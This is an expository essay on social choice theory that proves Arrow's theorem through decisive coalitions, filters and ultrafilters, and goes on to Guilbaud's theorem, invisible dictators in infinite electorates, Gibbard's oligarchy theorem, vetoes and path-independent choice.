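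Wilson's theorem also assumes that the group can compare every pair of options. Holliday and Kelley describe a rule for groups that can leave two options unranked, which is different from ranking them equally. The group adopts voter j's preference between two options if voter i is indifferent between them and j is not. In all other cases, it leaves them unranked. This rule has no dictator or reverse dictator, but i can keep any pair unranked by preferring either option to the other.

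### Does a reverse dictator have power?

A reverse dictator has as much control over the result as a dictator, although the terms "persecution" and "suppression" suggest a victim. If a reverse dictator switches from preferring x to y to preferring y to x, the group switches from ranking y above x to ranking x above y, whatever the other voters think. The rule therefore makes a reverse dictator, like an ordinary dictator, pivotal on every such pair in every profile.

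A reverse dictator who knows the rule can also control the group's ranking, by reporting the opposite of the ranking they want. To make the group rank x, y, z from best to worst, the voter reports z, y, x. Ordinary and reverse dictatorship then differ only in how the dictator fills in the ballot, as if one form used 1 for the best option and the other used 1 for the worst.

Whether the reverse dictator suffers depends on how the rule gets its information. A reverse dictator who reports honestly, out of ignorance or principle, decides every comparison but always gets the opposite of what they prefer. The same happens if officials infer the voter's preferences from past behaviour and don't let the voter report different ones. A social preference rule takes rankings as its input, and the theorem applies however those rankings were obtained.

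When a reverse dictator prefers x to y, the group ranks y above x, so a reverse dictator is not even a vetoer by the usual definition. The opposite case is Zelig, who always agrees with the group but does not influence it.

Misreporting preferences completely solves the reverse dictator's problem, but it helps much less in the other examples. Member 1 cannot replace the status quo with b, whatever ballot they cast, and the small party cannot vote for an option that isn't on offer. Member 3 can make c tie with a, but cannot remove a from the core, because members 1 and 2 both rank a first.

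## Why do Arrow's conditions leave only one deciding voter?

The last step in the proof of Wilson's theorem used Arrow's theorem without proving it. By Arrow's theorem, if there are finitely many voters and at least three options, a social preference rule has a dictator whenever it satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, and always produces a complete and transitive ranking.

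Together, these conditions restrict which coalitions can be decisive, although none of them is about power. The proof below uses these restrictions to show that one voter is decisive alone. It combines steps from Grossi and Monjardet and starts by assuming that no voter ranks two options as tied.

### From one pair of options to all of them

Suppose that in some profile the members of a coalition C prefer x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the group ranks x above y. By independence, the group ranks x above y in every profile with that split. So C prevails on one pair of options when everyone else opposes it.

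To be decisive, C would have to get its way on every pair, whatever the other voters prefer. It turns out that it does. Take a third option z, and suppose that the voters have these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Members of C | x, y, z |
| Everyone else | y first, then x and z in either order |

The group ranks x above y because C prevails on that pair. It ranks y above z by weak Pareto because every voter does. By transitivity, it ranks x above z. The voters outside C can rank x and z in any way, so by independence the group ranks x above z whenever C's members do.

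The previous step replaced y with z, and a similar argument replaces x with z. C's members rank the options z, x, y, and everyone else puts x last. The group then ranks z above x by weak Pareto and x above y because C prevails, so it ranks z above y. Replacing one option at a time extends C's power to every pair. For example, C's power extends from x over y to x over z, then to y over z, and then to y over x.

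Grossi calls this result the contagion lemma. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Decisive coalitions and coherence properties*, use Amartya Sen's name, the field expansion lemma. The lemma depends heavily on independence, because without it the group's ranking of x and z in this profile need not carry over to other profiles.

The lemma also needs profiles in which everyone prefers one option to another. Unrestricted domain guarantees that these exist, but they may not if preferences are restricted. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of people dividing a pie, each of whom cares only about the size of their own slice. If every option divides up the whole pie, no option can give everyone a larger slice than another does. Weak Pareto then never applies, so this proof cannot begin.

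### One side of every split wins

Now divide the voters into a coalition C and everyone else. Both sides cannot be decisive, since they might want opposite rankings. To show that one of them must be, suppose that C's members rank three options y, z, x, and everyone else ranks them x, y, z. All the voters prefer y to z, so the group ranks y above z. There are two possibilities:

- The group ranks y above x. Only C's members prefer y to x, so C has prevailed against everyone else and is decisive.
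- The group ranks x at least as high as y. Since it ranks y above z, it must rank x above z. Only the voters outside C prefer x to z, so they have prevailed against C and are decisive.

In simple-game terms, the list of decisive coalitions is proper and strong, so the coalitions that can prevent a ranking are the same ones that can decide. If a coalition can stop the group from ranking y above x, it can also get x ranked above y. It also follows that the group never ties two options unless some voter does, which Grossi proves separately.

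The five-member committee does not meet this requirement. Suppose members 1 and 3 rank the options y, z, x, and members 2, 4 and 5 rank them x, y, z. All five prefer y to z, so the committee ranks y above z. But members 1 and 2 disagree about x versus y and x versus z, so the committee ranks x level with both y and z. A transitive ranking cannot put y above z if both are level with x. Arrow's conditions exclude the committee because of its stalemates, even though it never produces a cycle.

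### Any three winning coalitions share a member

Majority rule with an odd number of voters has no stalemates, but it can produce cycles. Guilbaud found the condition that prevents them. Let S, T and W be winning coalitions, and suppose that no voter belongs to all three. Then give the voters these rankings:

| Voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Not in W | x, y, z |
| In W but not in S | y, z, x |
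| In both W and S, and therefore not in T | z, x, y |

Everyone in S prefers x to y, everyone in T prefers y to z, and everyone in W prefers z to x. All three coalitions are decisive, so the group ranks x above y, y above z and z above x.

These are the three rankings in Condorcet's example, where no voter belongs to all three majorities. A voter in all three would have to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible in a ranking. So a rule of this kind avoids cycles among three options exactly when every three winning coalitions have a member in common (in later terminology, when its Nakamura number is greater than three).

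The committee passes this test because members 1 and 2 belong to every winning coalition. Majority rule among the same five people fails it because {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4} have no common member. Arrow's conditions rule out both faults.

### Down to a single voter

If S and T are winning coalitions, their overlap, the set of voters who belong to both, must also be a winning coalition. If it were not, the voters outside the overlap would form a winning coalition, because one side of every split wins. No voter would then belong to all three winning coalitions, which would allow a cycle.

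If the number of voters is finite, taking the overlap of all the winning coalitions, two at a time, gives a winning coalition M that lies inside every other winning coalition. By weak Pareto, all the voters together always win, so the empty coalition never does, and M must have at least one member.

For any member i of M, the coalition of everyone except i cannot win, because its overlap with M would then be a winning coalition smaller than M, and none exists. The other side of the split, which is i alone, therefore wins. Since M lies inside every winning coalition, i is the only member of M. This voter is decisive alone, and so is a dictator.

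Bossert and Suzumura describe another way to find the same person. If one divides a decisive coalition into two parts, exactly one part is decisive, and one can keep dividing the decisive part until a single voter remains. With a million voters, this takes at most 20 divisions if each is as even as possible. The voting rule determines which part is decisive, so dividing the voters differently still leads to the same dictator.

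### Allowing voters to be indifferent

In Arrow's own theorem, voters may rank options as tied. Monjardet notes that a standard argument extends the result to rankings with ties, and traces the argument to a 1979 paper by the economist Julian Blau.

The theorem, applied to the profiles without ties, gives a voter d who is a dictator in those profiles. In any profile where d prefers x to y, even if some of the others are indifferent between them, we can move a third option z without changing any voter's comparison of x and y. Voter d puts z between x and y. The others can put z anywhere, as long as they don't tie it with x or y.

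No voter now ties x with z, so by independence the group ranks them as it would in a profile with no ties. It therefore follows d and ranks x above z. For the same reason, it ranks z above y. By transitivity it ranks x above y, and by independence it also did so in the original profile. Voter d is therefore a dictator in every profile.

Benedict Eastaugh's *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* allows ties from the beginning. It sorts the voters into those who prefer x to y, those who prefer y to x, and those who are indifferent, and handles the three groups together. The proof is more direct but has more cases to check.

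### Guilbaud's theorem

Arrow lectured in Paris in June 1952, at the institute where Guilbaud worked. His lecture and Guilbaud's paper on the same problem appeared later that year in the same issue of *Économie appliquée*. *Guilbaud's Theorem* (Eckert and Monjardet, 2009) reports that Guilbaud had been surprised to learn from a preprint of Arrow's book that Arrow did not know the voting paradox was Condorcet's.

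Monjardet's reconstruction of Guilbaud's theorem for rankings assumes that there are at least three voters and at least three options, and that nobody ranks two options as tied. A simple game then turns every profile into a ranking without ties or cycles if and only if its winning coalitions are exactly those that contain one particular voter.

Guilbaud assumed that the same coalitions win on every pair of options. Arrow did not, so his theorem needs the contagion lemma to prove it. After that, both proofs use the same steps: one side of every split wins, any three winning coalitions share a member, and, because the number of voters is finite, the winning coalitions narrow down to one voter. So for strict rankings, Arrow's theorem follows from the contagion lemma and Guilbaud's theorem.

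In another respect Guilbaud's result was broader. He considered any set of yes-or-no questions whose answers are logically connected. A ranking is one example, with questions such as "is x better than y?", but a court's findings are another. Eckert and Monjardet illustrate the problem with the "doctrinal paradox", which legal scholars described in 1986. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges answer as follows:

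| | Was the contract valid? | Was it broken? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. Judges 1 and 3 find that the contract was valid, judges 1 and 2 that it was broken, and judges 2 and 3 that the defendant is not liable. As in Condorcet's example, the contradiction arises because no judge belongs to all three majorities.

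Guilbaud required a rule to preserve every possible logical connection between questions, and derived the properties of winning coalitions from particular connections. If one proposition is the negation of another, the group must accept exactly one of them, so one side of every split must win. If p implies q, everyone who accepts p also accepts q, and the group must accept q if it accepts p, so a winning coalition must still win when it gains supporters. If two propositions are equivalent, the same people accept both, and the group must treat them alike. This gives a basis for assuming that the same coalitions win on every question, provided that the group settles each question by looking only at the votes on it.

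These demands are very strong. A court needs a rule that works for the questions before it, not for every possible set of questions. Eckert and Monjardet therefore do not consider Guilbaud's theorem stronger than a result that Christian List and Philip Pettit published in 2002. List and Pettit required only that the questions include two propositions and their conjunction, as in the contract case. But they also required the rule to treat the voters equally, which excludes more than dictators. They proved that no such rule can handle every question in the same way and always give consistent answers.

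Guilbaud gave only what he called an "intuitive" proof, and few people outside France read it, even after a shortened English translation appeared in 1966. Eckert and Monjardet name Murakami's 1968 book as one of the few works that took up Guilbaud's main contribution.

### Filters and ultrafilters

Mathematicians have a name for the pattern that the decisive coalitions form. A *filter* on a set of voters N is a collection F of coalitions with these properties:

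1. N belongs to F, and the empty coalition does not.
2. If S belongs to F and T contains S, then T belongs to F.
3. If S and T belong to F, so does their overlap, S ∩ T.

An *ultrafilter* is a filter that also contains, for every coalition C, either C or its complement. The mathematician Henri Cartan introduced filters and ultrafilters in 1937, and Grossi explains them as ways of making precise which subsets are "large". The whole set is large, a set is large when its complement is not, and the overlap of two large sets is large. Majorities fail the last condition because two majorities may share only one voter.

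The simplest kind of ultrafilter consists of all the coalitions that contain a particular voter i. Such an ultrafilter is called *principal*, and any other is called *free*. The argument that reduced M to one voter also shows that every ultrafilter on a finite set is principal. Guilbaud's proof relied on the idea of an ultrafilter, although he did not use the word. In handwritten notes that Eckert and Monjardet quote, he explained that a reference to Cartan's filters had seemed "too pompous", and that Cartan had wanted them for infinite sets, which Guilbaud was not studying.

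Monjardet showed in 1978 that a collection of coalitions is an ultrafilter if it contains one side of every split of the voters and any three coalitions in it have a voter in common. It follows that adding voters to a coalition in the collection always gives another coalition in the collection. If S were in the collection and a coalition T containing S were not, the complement of T would be in it, but S and the complement of T have no voter in common, which contradicts the second property.

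One can also define an ultrafilter as a filter that cannot be enlarged. To see why this is equivalent, suppose a filter contains neither C nor its complement. Then C overlaps every coalition in the filter, because otherwise the complement of C would contain one of them and so belong to the filter. Adding these overlaps, and every coalition that contains one, gives a larger filter. Bossert and Suzumura's proof adds only C, which is not enough. For example, if a filter on three voters contains only {1, 2, 3}, adding {1} alone doesn't produce a filter, because {1, 2} and {1, 3} are still missing.

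The difference between a filter and an ultrafilter helps to identify the condition that leaves only one voter. Eastaugh's proof that the overlap of two decisive coalitions S and T is decisive does not use the fact that one side of every split wins. It uses this profile instead:

| Voters | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| In both S and T | z, x, y |
| In S only | x, y, z |
| In T only | y, z, x |
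| In neither | y, x, z |

Coalition S makes the group rank x above y, and coalition T makes it rank z above x. The group therefore ranks z above y, although only voters who belong to both coalitions prefer z to y. By the contagion lemma, the overlap is decisive.

This argument requires only strict preferences, not ties, to be transitive. So the decisive coalitions still form a filter when the group preference is only quasi-transitive, as Bengt Hansson proved in a 1976 paper. The smallest decisive coalition may then have several members, which leads to the oligarchies discussed next. If ties must also be transitive, the filter becomes an ultrafilter and the smallest decisive coalition has only one member.

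### When the number of voters is infinite

The proof assumes finitely many voters only in the step that takes the overlap of all the winning coalitions. Fishburn showed in 1970 that this assumption is essential, because with infinitely many voters a social preference rule can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions and have no dictator. Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published a proof. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, and Hansson then explained the result with ultrafilters.

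No real electorate is infinite, but economists often use an infinite population as a model of a large market in which no individual matters. Bossert and Suzumura mention another use, in social choice over an infinite period of time.

Suppose there are infinitely many voters, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on, and none of them is a dictator. Then no voter is decisive alone. Whenever the voters are split into two groups, one group is decisive. Everyone except voter 1 is therefore a decisive coalition, and so is everyone except voter 2. The overlap of these two coalitions, everyone except voters 1 and 2, is also decisive. Repeating this step can exclude any finite number of voters, but it can never exclude all of them, because there are infinitely many.

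So every coalition that leaves out only finitely many voters is decisive. This doesn't determine whether the even-numbered or odd-numbered voters win when the two groups disagree, but one group must. If the even-numbered voters win, then either the multiples of four or the other even numbers must win, and so on through every possible division. A free ultrafilter consistently specifies which side wins in each division.

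Given such an ultrafilter, the group ranks x at least as high as y when the voters who do so form a coalition in the ultrafilter. If one such coalition ranks x at least as high as y, and another ranks y at least as high as z, the voters in both coalitions rank x at least as high as z. This overlap is also in the ultrafilter, so the group ranks x at least as high as z, and its ranking is therefore always transitive.

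Noguchi (2010), in *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, reports Hansson's calculation that, with finitely many options and an infinite number κ of voters, 2^(2^κ) rules satisfy Arrow's conditions without a dictator. This is also the total number of rules that satisfy the conditions. With a finite number n of voters and no ties, only n rules satisfy them, and each copies one voter's ranking.

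### Decisive coalitions of any size

An infinite electorate can avoid having a dictator, but it will still have very small decisive coalitions. Kirman and Sondermann used a measure, which gives each coalition a size between 0 and 1. The whole electorate has size 1, and the sizes of separate coalitions add up. The measure is *atomless* if every coalition of positive size contains a smaller one of positive size. For example, the voters might be the points on a line of length 1, with each segment's size equal to its length.

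Suppose we divide this line into 1,000 segments of equal length. If none of them were decisive, the complement of each would be, and so would the overlap of all 1,000 complements. But that overlap is empty, because every voter belongs to some segment, and the empty coalition is never decisive. So at least one segment is decisive. Two segments cannot both be decisive, because their overlap is also empty. A thousandth of the electorate can therefore get its way even when all the other voters disagree.

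If the electorate is divided into a million equal segments, one coalition with a millionth of the electorate is decisive, and the segments can be arbitrarily small. Kirman and Sondermann considered a stronger version of non-dictatorship that sets a minimum size for decisive coalitions. In an atomless electorate, no rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions meets this stronger condition, whatever the minimum.

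An atomless measure does not by itself exclude an ordinary dictator, because a rule could copy the preferences of the voter at the midpoint of the line. Noguchi therefore treats coalitions of size zero as negligible, so that a coalition counts as preferring x to y if almost all its members do. He proves that no negligible coalition is decisive, so a single voter cannot be decisive, although decisive coalitions can be arbitrarily small.

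Any voter can leave one of these small coalitions and the remaining members will still be decisive, because everyone except that voter is also a decisive coalition. No voter is therefore a vetoer, although any coalition that can block can also decide.

### Are invisible dictators real?

Each decisive coalition contains a smaller one, and so on without end, but no actual voter belongs to all of them. Kirman and Sondermann called the missing voter an invisible dictator. As Noguchi explains, they enlarged the set of voters by adding a point for every free ultrafilter. A principal ultrafilter corresponds to an actual voter, or visible dictator, and a free one corresponds to an idealised dictator whom actual voters can approximate.

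A series of elections shows what this approximation means. Suppose the voters rank three options without ties. There are six possible rankings, so the voters fall into six groups. One of these groups is decisive, and the collective ranking is the same as its members' ranking. For 1,000 elections, one can group the voters by their rankings in all of them. The number of possible combinations of rankings is enormous but finite, so one of these groups is again decisive, and its members get exactly the ranking they want in every election.

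In any finite series of elections, infinitely many voters win every time, so someone who observed only those elections could not tell that the electorate had no dictator. But each of these voters loses under some other profile, so no voter wins in every possible election.

Alain Lewis obtained a similar result in 1988 for rules that a computer could carry out. He proved that in each profile some voter agrees with all the group's strict preferences whenever that voter has a strict preference. Lewis called this voter a dictator, but Eastaugh points out that the voter can differ from one profile to the next and so is not a dictator in Arrow's sense.

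Bossert and Suzumura take a similar view of invisible dictators, accepting that these rules look dictatorial once one adds the extra points but denying that this makes the rules themselves dictatorial. That seems right, because no voter under these rules can change the result by changing one ballot, as a dictator could. If no voter ranks any options as tied, even a billion voters could change their ballots without affecting the result, because adding or removing finitely many voters never turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

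Although the invisible dictator is not an actual voter, these rules are still unfair because they give some coalitions more power than others of the same size. Suppose that the even-numbered voters are decisive and the odd-numbered ones are not. If voter 1 exchanges ballots with voter 2, voter 3 with voter 4, and so on, the result can be reversed, even though the two groups are equally numerous and differ only in their numbering. The rule treats voters equally only when finitely many of them exchange ballots.

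### Can anyone write down such a rule?

Nobody can explicitly construct a free ultrafilter on the set of all coalitions, either. To prove that free ultrafilters exist, mathematicians use principles such as the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. Eastaugh notes that, given the usual axioms of set theory without choice, Fishburn's theorem is equivalent to the statement that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter. Those axioms are not enough to prove this statement. So a free ultrafilter may exist without giving a committee any instructions it could follow.

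Eastaugh measures the difficulty more finely using *reverse mathematics*, a way to identify the assumptions a theorem needs by deriving them from the theorem. The derivations start from a weak system, RCA₀, that roughly corresponds to what a computer can do. The electorates in Eastaugh's study are countable, meaning that their voters can be numbered. The coalitions and profiles that the rule has to handle can be numbered too, which makes the domain smaller than Arrow's.

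Arrow's theorem can be proved in this weak system. Fishburn's theorem for countable electorates requires exactly one more principle, *arithmetical comprehension*, which guarantees that a set of numbers exists if it can be defined by a formula that refers only to numbers. This principle is much weaker than the axiom of choice, and ordinary results in analysis, such as the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem on bounded sequences, also require it. So for countable electorates, the existence of a rule without a dictator is no more doubtful than much of standard mathematics.

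Even when a rule without a dictator can be proved to exist, it may be impossible to compute. Eastaugh constructs an electorate in which any such rule could be used to solve the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

The construction starts with a computer that lists all the programs that eventually stop. For each program n, Bₙ is the coalition of voters numbered higher than n's position on the list.

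- If program n stops, it appears somewhere on the list, and Bₙ contains all but finitely many voters.
- If program n never stops, it does not appear, and Bₙ is empty.

Suppose that the members of Bₙ prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. If program n stops, Bₙ is decisive under any rule without a dictator, so the group ranks x above y. If it never stops, every voter prefers y to x, so the group does too. A computer that could work out the group ranking could therefore determine whether program n stops. Yet it can easily work out each voter's ballot, because it only needs to check the beginning of the list to find out whether, for example, voter 500 belongs to Bₙ.

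The difficulty depends on which coalitions can form. Suppose that, for every pair of options, each possible opinion about the pair is held by either finitely many voters or all but finitely many. The group can then follow the opinion that all but finitely many voters share. Eastaugh shows that this rule is computable. The odd-numbered voters can never all hold one opinion while the even-numbered voters all hold another, so the rule need not specify which group prevails.

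When the coalitions include every set of voters that a computer could list in order, such choices are unavoidable, and no computable rule satisfies Arrow's conditions without a dictator. In *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, Mihara nevertheless gives a concrete example of a non-dictatorial rule for infinite electorates. The rule uses an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no computer program can, to work out the group's preference between two options from a description of how the voters compare them.

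## When do several vetoers take the place of a dictator?

Under Arrow's conditions, a group that ranks x level with y and y level with z must also rank x level with z. People's own rankings do not always meet this requirement. Someone who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee may be indifferent between each cup and the next, but still prefer the first cup to the thousandth. Frederic Schick challenged the assumption that a rational group's indifference has to be transitive. Amartya Sen required only the group's strict preferences to be transitive, and found a rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions without a dictator.

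The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014) that all such rules replace the dictator with a group of vetoers. He wrote the paper for a Harvard graduate seminar that Arrow, Sen and John Rawls ran in 1968–69, as Weymark (2014) explains in *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014), a reply to Schick, Gibbard called the resulting system a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule in the old Polish parliament that let a single deputy block any bill.

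### Gibbard's theorem

Suppose there are finitely many voters and at least three options, and a social preference rule satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence. If the group preference is always complete and quasi-transitive, then there is exactly one coalition M with both of these properties, for every profile and every pair x and y:

1. *M is decisive.* If x Pᵢ y for every i in M, then x P y.
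2. *Each member is a vetoer.* If x Pᵢ y for even one i in M, then the group does not rank y above x.

Such a coalition is an *oligarchy*. A dictator is an oligarchy with one member.

The decisive coalitions still form a filter when only strict preferences have to be transitive. With finitely many voters, the intersection M of all decisive coalitions is therefore also decisive, which makes it the smallest one.

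Now suppose that in some profile a member i of M prefers x to y, but the group ranks y above x. Place a third option z in the rankings without changing how anyone compares x and y:

| Voters | Position of z |
|---|---|
| Member i | Between x and y, so the ranking is x, z, y |
| The other members of M | Below both x and y |
| Everyone outside M | Above both x and y |

Every member of M prefers x to z, so the group ranks x above z. By independence it still ranks y above x, and so by quasi-transitivity it ranks y above z. But only the members of M other than i prefer y to z, and everyone else prefers z to y. By the contagion lemma, M without i would then be decisive, which is impossible because M is the smallest decisive coalition. So i is a vetoer.

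No other coalition can be an oligarchy. Any other decisive coalition contains M and at least one outsider, and M can overrule the outsider.

Arrow's theorem reduces M to one voter because one side of every split has to win. That step requires ties to be transitive, as well as strict preferences. With quasi-transitivity alone, it is possible that neither side wins.

### An oligarchy and the five-member committee

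Suppose voters 1 and 2 form an oligarchy among five voters. A coalition wins if it contains both of them, which gives 8 winning coalitions, one for each subset of the other three voters. A coalition blocks if it contains at least one of them, which gives 24 blocking coalitions.

In the five-member committee, members 1 and 2 need a third supporter, so there is one fewer winning coalition and one more blocking set. Because of this difference, Gibbard's theorem does not apply to the committee. The coalitions {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} both win, but their overlap, {1, 2}, does not. The winning coalitions are therefore not a filter, and the committee's ranking need not be quasi-transitive.

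Members 1 and 2 of the committee form a *collegium*, the set of voters who belong to every winning coalition. An oligarchy is a collegium that can win without outside support. A 1976 paper by Blair, Bordes, Kelly and Suzumura, reprinted in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (Suzumura 2007), describes the move from an oligarchy to a collegium that needs outside help as a step in a democratic direction, because some outsiders become essential to particular winning coalitions. In the committee, member 3 is essential to {1, 2, 3}, whereas in the oligarchy, members 3, 4 and 5 can matter only when member 1 or member 2 is indifferent.

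### Tied or unranked?

A group could also leave options unranked when its leading members disagree. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, allowed unranked pairs but kept full transitivity, and again found an oligarchy.

The proof above never uses completeness, so it applies to any quasi-transitive group preference, complete or not. Stronger requirements determine what happens when one oligarch prefers x to y and another prefers y to x:

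- *If the group must compare every pair*, the vetoes rule out both strict rankings, and only a tie is left.
- *If ties must also be transitive*, a veto excludes more. Suppose that member i prefers x to y but the group ranks y at least as high as x. In the profile from the proof, the group ranks x above z, so full transitivity again makes it rank y above z, which leads to the same contradiction. An oligarch who prefers x to y can therefore prevent a tie as well, and a disagreement leaves the pair unranked.

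If its oligarchs disagreed about two options, a group that has to meet both requirements would need to tie them, but it cannot. Its oligarchs can therefore never disagree. Since unrestricted domain allows any two people to disagree, there can be only one oligarch. This is another way to reach Arrow's theorem.

| Group preference | When two oligarchs disagree |
|---|---|
| Complete and quasi-transitive (Gibbard) | The options are tied |
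| Transitive, possibly incomplete (Weymark) | The options are unranked |
| Complete and transitive (Arrow) | Impossible, because there is only one oligarch |

Treating disagreements as ties rather than gaps changes the final choice only under some methods of choosing. Take two oligarchs with the rankings y, x, z and x, z, y, who agree only that x is better than z. If the group chooses every option that has nothing ranked above it, it chooses x and y under either treatment. Weymark points out that, for a given oligarchy, the two treatments always lead to the same choice under this method when no voter is indifferent between options.

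But the group might choose only options that it ranks at least as high as every other option. Both x and y qualify if they are tied, but if there is a gap because the group has not compared them, neither qualifies and the group chooses nothing.

The example also gives a reason to prefer Weymark's description. If y and z were equally good, anything better than z should also be better than y. Both oligarchs agree that x is better than z, yet the group doesn't rank x above y. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and they often use it to show that some options are not comparable. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, also favour Weymark's approach, because they find it easier to give up completeness than transitivity.

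### Who decides when an oligarch is indifferent?

Gibbard's theorem determines the result when every oligarch has a strict preference. If member 1 prefers x to y and member 2 is indifferent, the group cannot rank y above x, but the theorem does not determine whether it ranks x above y.

*Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann, 2018) fills this gap for cases where both the voters and the group may leave options unranked. If there are at least three options, the rule satisfies independence, and the group follows unanimous preferences, including unanimous ties, then there is a smallest decisive coalition whose members all have vetoes. If one of these members cannot compare x and y, the group cannot compare them either, so a member can block a decision by having no view.

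Around this inner group there may be other voters who matter only when some of its members are indifferent. Eisermann gives an example with three voters, in which 1 and 2 are the inner group:

| Between x and y | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 both have a preference | Their shared preference, or no ranking if they disagree |
| 1 has a preference and 2 is indifferent | 1's preference |
| 2 has a preference and 1 is indifferent | 2's preference, or no ranking if 3 has the opposite one |
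| 1 and 2 are both indifferent | 3's preference |

Members 1 and 2 have equal power whenever both care about the result. But member 1 can decide alone when member 2 doesn't care, while member 3 can still oppose member 2 when member 1 doesn't care. A list of decisive coalitions would not show this difference, because it covers only cases where all of a coalition's members have strict preferences.

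If every voter and the group must compare every pair of options, the inner group has only one member. The arrangement is then a chain of command like the one in Mossel and Tamuz's company, but with one person at every level. If the group must also rank x above y whenever someone prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x, every voter has a place in the chain. With n voters, there are then exactly n! possible rules, or 120 for five voters.

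### Giving everyone a veto

An oligarchy of two treats the other three voters unfairly. *Anonymity* requires the result to stay the same whenever voters exchange rankings. Under this requirement, the oligarchy has to include everyone.

Sen's rule, the *Pareto extension rule*, is of this kind. Sen proved that it is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, independence, anonymity and the *strong Pareto principle*, and always produces a complete and quasi-transitive group preference. The strong Pareto principle requires the group to rank x at least as high as y if everyone does, and to rank x above y if, in addition, someone prefers x to y.

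Weymark derives Sen's result from the oligarchy theorem. There are only three cases, apart from exchanging x and y:

- Someone prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x. By the strong Pareto principle, the group ranks x above y.
- Everyone is indifferent. By the same principle, the group ranks x and y as tied.
- Some voters prefer x and others prefer y. Anonymity makes everyone an oligarch, so both sides have vetoes and the options are tied.

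If the group preference must be transitive but may be incomplete, the same conditions lead to the *strong Pareto rule*, which leaves the options unranked in the third case.

Both rules treat voters equally, but they seldom settle anything. Suppose that each of five voters is equally likely to prefer x or y, independently of the others. The chance that the group ranks one above the other is then twice the number of winning coalitions divided by 32:

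| Rule | Winning coalitions | Chance of a strict ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 16 | 100% |
| Dictatorship of member 1 | 16 | 100% |
| Oligarchy of members 1 and 2 | 8 | 50% |
| Five-member committee | 7 | 44% |
| Oligarchy of all five | 1 | 6% |

Each additional oligarch halves the chance of a strict ranking. With 20 oligarchs it is one in 524,288. Real voters often agree for good reasons, so a group would reach a strict ranking more often than this, but a single dissenter can still prevent one. If 999 voters prefer x to y and one prefers y to x, the Pareto extension rule gives a tie, just as it would if the numbers were reversed.

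In a passage that Duddy and Piggins quote, Gibbard calls the system that the theorem describes "a terrible way to govern a large group". A few oligarchs can get their way whatever anyone else wants, while a large number will rarely be unanimous, so the slightest controversy will paralyse the group.

Giving someone else a casting vote would break the ties that cause the paralysis, but those ties also kept the group preference consistent. Suppose that member 3 decides whenever oligarchs 1 and 2 disagree. Any two of the three who agree then win, so this is majority rule among them, which produces a cycle when they have the rankings in Condorcet's example.

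Duddy and Piggins consider a milder kind of veto. Under their *proportional rule*, a group prefers x to y to a degree between 0 and 1, roughly the share of voters who prefer x to y. One dissenter among 1,000 voters reduces the degree from 1 to 0.999. Any voter can therefore keep the degree below 1, but no voter alone can reduce it to 0.

Whether these weak vetoes are possible depends on how transitivity is defined for degrees of preference. In Condorcet's example, two thirds of the voters prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, but only one third prefer A to C. One definition requires the degree for A over C to be at least the sum of the first two degrees minus 1, which is 1/3 here, and the proportional rule satisfies it. Another requires at least their product, 4/9, which the rule doesn't reach. Duddy and Piggins prove that ordinary, strong vetoes return if positive degrees always combine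 to give a positive degree, as they do under multiplication.

Where weak vetoes are possible, the group still has to turn its degrees of preference into a choice. If it acts only on a degree of 1, it needs unanimity again. If it acts on any degree above one half, it uses majority rule, and the cycle returns.

### Can one voter break a tie?

Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein published the first proof of Gibbard's theorem in 1972. They also studied *positive responsiveness*, which requires a rule to react to small changes in favour of an option. Suppose a group ranks x at least as high as y. One voter then moves from preferring y to being indifferent, or from being indifferent to preferring x, and nobody else changes. The group must now rank x above y. A single voter can therefore break any tie, as under majority rule.

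Positive responsiveness excludes all oligarchies with two or more members if there are at least three voters. When two oligarchs disagree about x and y, the options are tied, and they stay tied however a third voter's preference changes. So with at least three voters and three options, no rule satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence, non-dictatorship and positive responsiveness while always producing a complete and quasi-transitive group preference.

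Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein's other theorem only requires the group preference to be complete and acyclic. With at least four voters and three options, a rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and positive responsiveness must then have a vetoer.

How much this matters depends on whether a change in one voter's preference should be enough to break any tie. Suzumura and co-authors admit that positive responsiveness is a strong condition. A rule that requires six votes out of nine violates it, since a five-to-four vote counts as a tie and remains one if a single voter becomes indifferent. People who adopt such a rule usually want decisions to be hard to change. Without positive responsiveness, the vetoes that remain depend on the number of options. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) showed that if there are more options than voters, some voter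 must be able to veto at least a critical number of pairwise decisions.

### Choosing without a ranking

A group might not need a ranking at all, as long as it can choose from whatever options are available. Let C(S) be the options that it chooses from a set S. The economist Charles Plott argued that a major reason for requiring transitivity was to stop the agenda from affecting the result, and proposed asking for this directly. A group's choices are *path-independent* if, for all sets S and T,

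C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

The group can divide the options into two sets, choose from each, and then choose again from the options it chose. The result must be the same however it divides the original options.

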